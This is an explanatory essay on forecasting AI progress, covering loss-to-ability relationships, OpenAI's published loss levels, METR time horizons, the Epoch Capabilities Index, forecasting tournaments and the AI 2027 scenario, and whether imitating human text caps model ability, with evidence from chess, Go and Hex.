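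Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the forecasts for eleven of the twelve benchmarks were within 3 points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. An equation that allowed for one break was slightly less accurate, with an average error of 2.5 points and an error of 8.1 points on GSM8K.

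Several choices made the forecasting easier. Apple's team used well-known benchmarks and trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter. It also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit, because such scores are too noisy. This is sensible, but it leaves the method with no data to fit when every small model is still near chance, as in the case Wei's team described. The extrapolation was also short, at a factor of 6.7, whereas the Delphi team forecast loss at 333 times the computing power of its largest fitted run.

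OpenAI made a much longer extrapolation for GPT-4, using models with a thousandth of the computing power to forecast the average logarithm of its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. As models grew, performance on the whole set improved smoothly, but on some individual problems it fell before it rose, or rose before it fell.

The Apple forecasts predict scores directly from computing power, without using loss. Krajewski and colleagues argue that the usual two-stage method, which uses computing power to predict loss or a similar quantity and then uses that to predict accuracy, compounds the errors of both stages. They found that the direct method gave better extrapolations. Predictions of benchmark scores may therefore be better without loss, even if loss is the most regular quantity available.

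There is still good evidence that loss tracks ability under controlled conditions. Several groups, including Du's and Gadre's, found that two models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss tend to perform equally well on tasks, even if one is larger and the other has seen more tokens. When the training data differ, as with C4 and RedPajama, equal loss no longer implies equal scores.

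### Pachocki's loss levels

In November 2026 OpenAI published losses for its models back to GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal that developers agree on limits. In the accompanying essay, Pachocki argues that progress in training better predictors is "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". OpenAI had tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

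A model can at first lower its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common facts. Once it has learned those, more of the remaining avoidable loss lies in passages that are hard to predict without following the reasoning, such as the next line of a proof or of a complicated program. Further improvement can therefore come from capturing some of that reasoning, which is why lower loss might bring new abilities. But it can also come from learning rarer facts and phrases, and the average loss does not show how much each contributed.

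Pachocki links abilities to particular levels of loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the levels in the table below. The perplexities and typical probabilities can both be calculated from the losses. A typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability | Model or ability |
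|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities" expected |

GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT, and models at about 0.76 solved open mathematics problems. The typical probability of a token differs between them by ten percentage points. No one could have predicted the mathematical ability from that difference. Pachocki's argument also relies on skill at predicting code going along with skill at proving theorems, because the test text is code.

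The matching is also weak because the measured loss belongs to the base model, while a model that writes proofs has also gone through post-training. Pachocki notes that letting a model reason in writing before it answers does not reduce its measured perplexity, though it helps a great deal with mathematics. Nobody knows whether a base model with GPT-4's loss could solve open problems after post-training with 2026 methods, so nobody can say how much a loss of 0.76 contributed to the achievement.

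With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which may distort the early part of the scale. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. Each token is harder to predict when tokens are longer. If a text has 1,000 tokens and an average loss of 0.91 per token, the total loss is 910. A model with the same total loss over 950 longer tokens would have an average of 0.96, although it predicts the text equally well.

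Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 deserves some credit as a forecast made in advance. The computing power needed to reach it depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. For illustration, with the exponent of 0.155 that follows from DeepMind's constants, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three times the computing power if the irreducible loss were 0.3, and about 40 times if it were 0.6. If it were above 0.70, no model could enter the window. Better training methods could reduce those multiples, and Pachocki thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

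Don't Worry About the Vase quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. A claim about everyone is hard to verify, and OpenAI's HumanEval forecast is a partial counterexample because it concerned a specific ability and was made before the model existed. But that forecast extended a curve for programming problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. Open mathematics problems had no such curve, and people began discussing the 0.76 level only after a model had reached it.

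Pachocki's forecast for the next window does not name the abilities it predicts, a weakness that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also found in claims about emerging abilities. "Transformative capabilities" could mean a new kind of scientific discovery, fully automated programming or skilled persuasion, so the forecast could come true even though no one could have used it to decide what to prepare for.

### Models with nearly equal loss

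The clearest evidence against reading abilities from loss comes from pairs of models whose losses barely differ. Kaplan answered OpenAI's essay in December 2026 by comparing losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
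| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica compared GPT-4o with o3, which scored 22 points higher. The o1 model, which like o3 learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, had already scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against predicting ability from loss, because it has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

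The results from these four OpenAI models do not show that loss is unimportant. The sample is small and comes from one period, when the arrival of reasoning models brought an unusually large change in method. GPT-4.5 also had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher without o1's kind of training, which would be expected if lower loss makes models more capable. Raschka says loss still correlates well with how capable models seem in practice.

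The correlation has been weaker over OpenAI's history. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A forecaster in 2023 who knew the next three years' losses in advance would have predicted almost no progress.

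Ivanov measured how much ability changes at fixed loss across a wider set of models. The 19 open-weight reasoning models in the sample were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. The date stands in for all improvements over time that loss doesn't reflect, including those in post-training.

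At fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the estimate of about half. The equation uses both loss and date, and together they account for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Their separate contributions are uncertain, because the sample has only 19 models and loss tends to fall over time. Restricting the sample to a single developer's models could change the estimate considerably.

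Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from GPT-4o to o3. OpenAI released the two less than a year apart, and their 22-point gap at equal loss is about three times Ivanov's annual figure, though the two indexes may not share a scale. Ivanov's rate measures steady improvement within one way of building models, and a new way could add much more in a short time.

Loss can also improve faster than measured ability. The capability indexes did not show the break in trend that appeared in OpenAI's losses in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation suggested by METR researchers. Models may differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens as they work, and a measure of next-token prediction would miss this. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed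 less thoroughly than its usual reports.

In principle, a model can be highly capable without having low loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. No developer would build this model for its own sake, but the connection between loss and ability does depend on how developers train models, and it can change when their methods do.

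### More abilities or particular ones

Averages over many tasks follow loss much better than single tasks do. Gadre and colleagues found that average error across tasks fell in an orderly way with loss, but 28 of the 46 individual tasks that Lourie's team re-examined behaved irregularly. Irregular tasks can still produce an orderly average. If 50 abilities each appeared suddenly at a different level of loss, and those levels were spread evenly over some range, the number of abilities a model has would rise steadily as loss fell. A forecaster could then predict that number without being able to say which ability would come next.

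The same distinction helps explain why Ivanov and Lourie's team reached different conclusions about validation text. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that the choice made little difference to the result. This makes Toby Ord's complaint that OpenAI measured loss on code while training recent models more heavily on code somewhat less worrying. But Ivanov was predicting a combined score from many benchmarks, and measured each loss on a mixture of three datasets. Losses on individual datasets did not always agree as closely. Lourie's team looked at one task at a time and found that the choice of text could reverse the comparison.

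A lower loss therefore suggests that a model can do more than another with comparable training data and post-training. If their training data or post-training differ, that inference can be wrong, as with GPT-4.5 and o3. To predict which abilities will appear, a forecaster needs measurements of the task itself from models that already have some success at it. The Apple results suggest that such forecasts can be good over a few multiples of computing power. For a task on which every existing model fails, a predicted loss of 0.69 is a reason to expect surprises but gives little guidance about what they will be.

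## Trends over time and the record of AI forecasts

Most charts of AI progress have dates on the horizontal axis. A trend on such a chart stays straight only while the combined effect of spending, data and better methods grows at a steady rate.

A small extension of the scaling law makes this explicit. Suppose that better data and methods act as a multiplier on computing power. The reducible loss then falls at the rate

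−d ln(L − E)/dt = γ(g_C + g_A)

where g_C is the growth rate of computing power and g_A is the growth rate of efficiency, both in natural logarithms per year. Take DeepMind's γ of 0.155, computing power that grows fivefold a year and efficiency that grows 1.9-fold. The reducible loss falls by about 29 per cent a year. If growth in computing power slows to twofold, it falls by about 19 per cent. A forecaster who knew γ exactly would have missed the change.

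The efficiency figure comes from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took a public model recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

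Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the result may not carry over to leading models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Nobody can divide past progress cleanly between computing power and ideas when methods behave this way, because the value of each idea depends on how much computing power is used.

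AI's help with research complicates the trend further, since it makes the rate of progress depend on the level already reached. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

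### Time horizons

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. It noted that the pace might have risen in 2024, but had only six data points for this. A later update, described in *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

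The doubling time of this trend is better established than the length of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

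If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. The estimated horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. The table extends that figure at three doubling times.

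| Doubling time | November 2025 (8 months) | February 2026 (11 months) | November 2026 (20 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 hours | 3.0 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 4 months | 4.0 hours | 6.7 hours | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 4.7 hours | 8.3 hours | 47 hours |
| **Measured** | **4.8 hours** | **about 12 hours** | **up to 27 hours** |

The first measurement, for Claude Opus 4.5, comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein. The second is the uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the third is the highest figure Kinniment and colleagues give for a public model.

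The original trend's projections were too low at all three dates, and by November 2026 they were too low by a factor of 3.7. The projection based on a 3.6-month doubling time was too high by a factor of 1.7 on that date. Growth from 1 to 27 hours in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. This can still be consistent with a fitted doubling time of 3.6 months, because a fitted line need not pass through its first point. A line at 35 minutes in March 2025 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 27 hours in November 2026. METR also used new, harder tasks for the latest figure, so errors in the first and last measurements may not cancel. Small errors in the doubling time also matter over 20 months, since changing 3.6 months by 10 per cent moves the final projection from 47 hours to 33 or 72.

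The 3.6-month rate also doesn't test forecasting, since METR estimated it from data that included the later models. The four-month rate is a fairer test. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 post from inside METR, extended both the seven-month and four-month trends and favoured the four-month one. On that trend, AI would complete tasks of one working month (167 hours) by the end of 2027, compared with the end of 2029 on the seven-month trend. So far the four-month trend has done well, missing by less than a fifth after 20 months.

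Commenters on the post disagreed about how far to extend its trend lines. One argued that developers were quickly scaling up reinforcement learning to use as much computing power as pretraining. Once it caught up, the commenter argued, progress would return to its old rate, less than a year ahead of the earlier trend. The same commenter expected spending to slow because a five-gigawatt data centre campus would cost about $200 billion. The post advised against extending either line much past one working month because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Another commenter guessed that the horizon would reach ten years by the end of 2028.

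Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about two working months by the end of 2028, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 20 working months. The estimate of ten working years equals 120 working months. The highest estimate for a date two years away is therefore about 60 times the lowest, although the forecasters had nearly the same past data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

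The index accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, and Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40 per cent, in October of that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether accounting for such breaks improves predictions. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, scored them on the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process.

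A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, was the best predictor of the index, time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

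Several other curves fit nearly as well on the measures that had accelerated. Some of these keep getting steeper, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The candidates ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Six months of new data is often too little to tell such curves apart, even though their predictions for ten years ahead differ widely.

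Scores in autumn 2026 were above trend. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024, the best score should have reached about 168. Another Epoch AI estimate, cited by Ivanov, is 16.6 points a year, which would give about 170. The record is therefore four to six points above trend. The interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so these results are weak evidence that scores are now rising faster.

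The best score at any time is the highest from any developer, so its trend can change slope when a different company takes the lead. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not accelerate then, but their rate of improvement increased by a similar factor of about two in late 2025.

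On this reading, Anthropic's later acceleration may be due only to its adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or more after OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because coding agents were not yet good enough. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A change of method would steepen Anthropic's trend line once, whereas growing help from AI should keep steepening it, and other companies' lines too.

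### The break in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's loss figures show the largest break of the three trends. Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two lines to the models OpenAI had released since GPT-3.5, excluding an unreleased model shown on the same chart. Loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast as the earlier 0.022 a year. According to Techkoll, METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on the fitting method.

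Extending the old line from February to November 2026 gives a fall in loss of about 0.02, while the new line gives 0.12. After nine months the forecast was wrong by 0.10, which is as much as the two sets of DeepMind constants differ when extrapolated to ten thousand times the computing power. The comparison is rough because the two losses come from different kinds of text, but it shows how quickly a trend over time can fail.

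People had already misread the flat years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* observed that returns to pretraining appeared to have weakened. It added that GPT-5 probably was not built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI saw little to gain from one. Raschka argued the same year that pretraining had not plateaued and was merely less exciting than reinforcement learning. Outsiders had only dates to go by, so they could not tell whether more computing power had stopped helping or OpenAI had not managed to use it.

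gw's explanation, a backlog of research and computing power, is of the second kind. It draws on a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for one or more further increases in scale.

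*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same mechanism in a different setting. If developers agreed to stop lowering loss but kept finding better methods, unused improvements would build up. A company that then dropped the limit could progress very quickly until it was close to the original trend. A company held back by technical failures should progress in the same burst once it solves them. Don't Worry About the Vase offers some support for this account, noting that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025. The first part of the steep decline therefore returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached.

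If the 2026 decline was a burst of this kind, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the next few years than either line. Loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for the models that solved open mathematics problems in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year. From 0.76, loss would reach 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's window, in less than five months at the recent rate, about a year at the average rate and almost three years at the old rate. Choosing between these estimates would require knowing the computing power behind each point and the loss that the old methods would have reached with it, and OpenAI has published neither.

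Part of the break may also be an artefact of the measurement, as Toby Ord suspects. If the training text of recent models contained a larger share of code, loss on OpenAI's sample of code would fall faster than loss on other text. Ivanov's results with open-weight models weaken this objection but do not settle it, because Ivanov had no access to OpenAI's models and could not check whether their training text changed in early 2026.

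GPT-4o's longer tokens may also distort the chart. If OpenAI did not correct for them, its models improved more in 2023 and 2024 than the chart shows, which makes the early line too flat and the break too sharp. The longer tokens could not explain the decline during 2026, because the newer models came long after that change.

Anthropic measured its loss on different data from OpenAI, so its curve provides a partial check on OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. An artefact of OpenAI's test sample alone would not produce a faster fall at Anthropic. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Together, these patterns fit the idea that something sped up pretraining across the industry and that OpenAI was also catching up.

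The absence of a break in the capability indices in early 2026 is harder to explain. METR expected one because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. Models may gain different amounts from extra output tokens, which could explain the difference. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich set out this hypothesis in a research note of 5 December 2026. Techkoll reports that Epoch AI's index and METR's own both let models use output tokens flexibly. A model that uses them well can therefore score higher with the same loss.

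Suppose, as a made-up example, that an index rises by 14 points a year. Before 2026, 2 of those points come from lower loss and 12 from better use of tokens. Afterwards, 10 come from lower loss and 4 from better use of tokens. The index stays on a straight line while the loss curve bends sharply. This offset would be less of a coincidence if the two kinds of work compete for the same researchers and computing power. The index trend also mixes several companies, while the loss data come from one. If the high scores of autumn 2026 turn out to be the start of a steeper trend, the break in ability may have come later than the break in loss.

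### Tournaments and surveys

Human forecasters can consider things that a fitted line leaves out, such as failed training runs and new methods. The largest scored test of whether this helps is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated long-run risks to humanity and answered short-run questions whose outcomes are now known.

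Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's 2025 scoring covered three benchmarks (in mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts in the tournament's subjects had given them 24.6 per cent. For an Olympiad gold by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects.

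In surveys, AI researchers have predicted some advances too late and others too early. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so in late 2022. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff by about 2022, which did not happen.

Longer-range forecasts have been unstable. Respondents to Grace's 2022 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later, the estimate from 2,778 researchers was 2047. The 2023 estimate for when every occupation could be fully automated was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

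In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute collected these forecasts in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's results in mathematics. It is too early to score them, but the dates are much later than those expected by the people who have staked most on short timelines.

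### A scenario with dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
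| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, measured progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate that Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. At those rates, a predicted year of progress takes 16 to 18 months. The scenario was still much more accurate about AI than most of the tournament's participants had been. Participants in a separate forecasting survey for 2025 made similar errors, overestimating the year-end SWE-bench score (they predicted 88 per cent, and the result was 81) and underestimating AI companies' revenue by about half.

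The grade depends on the method of calculation. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 per cent, with a median of 84 per cent. Time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, though they have made the individual gradings public.

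Their later forecasts moved in both directions. In February 2026 they inferred from the slower pace that the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had brought his median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. He changed the date partly because time horizons were growing faster, and partly because he lowered the 80 per cent time horizon thought necessary for such a coder from three years to one.

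That second change shows a weakness that a better trend line cannot fix. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. If the horizon doubles every four months, raising the requirement from one year to three delays the forecast date by about six months. The date can move much further depending on whether the trend is assumed to keep accelerating.

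In November 2026 the group again brought its dates forward, this time sharply. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November was less than 4 per cent. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

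They reached the new dates partly by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. This is a reasonable way to use the estimate, but any error in it carries over to the dates. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration mostly reflects a late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, the discarded runs may have been more accurate. Their simpler extrapolations, which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, mostly rely on the same recent acceleration, so they add less support than the same number of independent estimates would.

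### Using a record beyond its range

Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve more often than they have overestimated it, and those who took recent trends seriously have done better than those who expected a return to older ones. This is a reason to give trend extrapolations more weight for the next year or two, but a much weaker reason to trust the same forecasters about systems far above human level.

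Many past forecasting errors share a cause. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning raised scores on mathematics and programming and also lengthened time horizons, so forecasters who failed to foresee them were wrong about all three. Twenty questions that depend on one development provide little more evidence about a forecaster's judgment than a single question, and a forecaster who foresaw that development may have made one lucky guess.

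The tournament also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. The experts did better on the Olympiad question, where they had given the actual result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. But the institute found no clear relation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so the short-run scores do not show which group's estimate for 2100 is more reliable.

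All the questions scored so far had answers that people could check, such as an exam result or a company's revenue. Suppose a method has a probability r of giving a correct forecast wherever it applies, a probability q of still applying beyond human level, and a probability s of being right by luck if it does not. Its chance of being right beyond human level is then qr + (1 − q)s. If q is 0.6 and s is 0.1, an excellent record that raises r from 0.80 to 0.95 increases that chance only from 52 to 61 per cent, and even a perfect record would increase it only to 64 per cent. Raising it further requires evidence about q, which has to come from fields such as chess where machines have already passed the best humans.

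## Whether anything changes at human level

A forecasting method could fail at human level for two separate reasons. Progress might slow at that point because people wrote the text that models learn from. Or progress might continue but tests might stop measuring it, because people also write the tests and set the standard for passing them. Games provide evidence on both points, since machines overtook the best chess and Go players years ago. Mathematics also began to provide evidence in 2026.

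### The argument that human text caps a model

In pretraining, a model gets a lower loss by giving more probability to what a person wrote. Its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in human writing, mistakes included. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people who write out an answer to a physics puzzle get it right. A model with the lowest possible loss gives a right answer a probability of 0.3, and its average loss on whether the answer is right or wrong is about 0.61. A model that could solve the puzzle and gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of about 3.23, because it would give a probability of only 0.01 to the wrong answers that the other 70 per cent wrote. Training on this text would push this model back towards the common mistakes.

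If nothing else were going on, ability would level off near that of the people who wrote the training text, while loss kept falling smoothly towards its floor. The relationship between loss and ability would break, so we couldn't predict the change from a loss curve. Unlike most guesses about where a trend might break, which are arbitrary, this one includes a reason for it to happen at human level.

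### Ways past the cap

Yudkowsky replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a text can be much harder to predict than to write. One of his examples is a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The writer picks 53 and 61, multiplies them and puts the product, 3,233, first. A model that reads 3,233 has to factor it to predict what comes next. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still pick and multiply them in a fraction of a second, but there is no known practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Similarly, to predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model would need to know how the experiment came out, which the researchers learned only by running it.

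So perfect prediction would take more than human ability, but training may never get near it. Yudkowsky grants that a language model will not factor large numbers this way. Passages of this kind make up a small share of all tokens and barely affect the average loss. The physics puzzle also remains a problem, because a model could learn the right answer and still write the wrong one where a typical author would.

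A model also learns from many authors at once. Suppose that 30 per cent of authors answer the puzzle correctly and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong answers, with 7 per cent giving each. The right answer is then the most common, so a model that always gives its most probable answer will be right every time, even though most authors were wrong. But if 40 per cent of authors share one mistake, that model will be wrong every time. Developers can approach this behaviour by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable tokens.

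For *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000 on the website Lichess. At low temperature, the models played at about 1,500. Models trained on games from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, apparently because the games were less varied. Training on many people's work can lift a model to their combined judgment and give it broader knowledge than any one of them has, but it does not correct mistakes that most of them make.

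Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples if something can check the answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The checker might be a set of software tests, a proof checker or the rules of a game. The model must succeed occasionally to learn this way. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, but if it succeeds once in a billion, that chance falls to one in a million. Developers therefore need problems that range from easy to hard, and a model may not learn to solve a hard problem if there are no easier, related ones to train on.

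DeepMind ran something close to a direct test in Go with AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and learned only by playing itself (Silver et al., *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). For comparison, the team trained a similar network to predict human experts' moves. That network remained better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Training on human games helped the other network at first but later limited it, much as the cap argument would predict for a model that only imitates.

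### Crossing the human range in games

Chess programs kept improving as they passed through the range of human skill. Mac Hack VI, from MIT, entered tournaments in 1967 and earned a rating of about 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player. Belle reached master level, at about 2,250, in 1983, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated 2,795. These dates and ratings imply an average gain of about 47 points a year up to master level and 39 a year from there to the champion's level.

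Lists that rate programs by their games against one another now put the best above 3,500, while the human record is 2,882. Taken at face value, these ratings imply slower progress since 1997, at roughly 25 points a year. Some of the slowdown probably comes from chess itself, because two very strong programs that start from the normal position nearly always draw, and draws pull ratings together. Organisers of computer tournaments now use lopsided starting positions to get decisive results.

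Go programs took longer than chess programs to play well, but then improved much faster. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave the program Many Faces of Go a head start of 29 stones and still beat it. By about 2012 the best programs had reached the level of strong amateurs, and in March 2016 AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol. Go programs thus took about four years to get from strong amateur level to beating Lee, while chess programs took 14 years to get from master to champion.

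Part of the difference comes from how fast developers add computing power. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how computing power affects playing strength in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a rhombic board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero's method, a successor to AlphaGo Zero's. Jones then anchored the networks' ratings by having the strongest ones play MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

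On every board, the best rating attainable with a given amount of computing power was flat at first, at the level of random play. It then climbed by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and levelled off only at perfect play, the limit set by the rules of the game. During the climb, doubling the computing power adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly 70 per cent of games against the weaker network (Jones rounds this to two-thirds). Jones had wondered whether ratings would jump suddenly, as if a network had found some key insight, but they did not. A good human player's rating lies somewhere between random and perfect play, and the curve doesn't bend anywhere along the climb.

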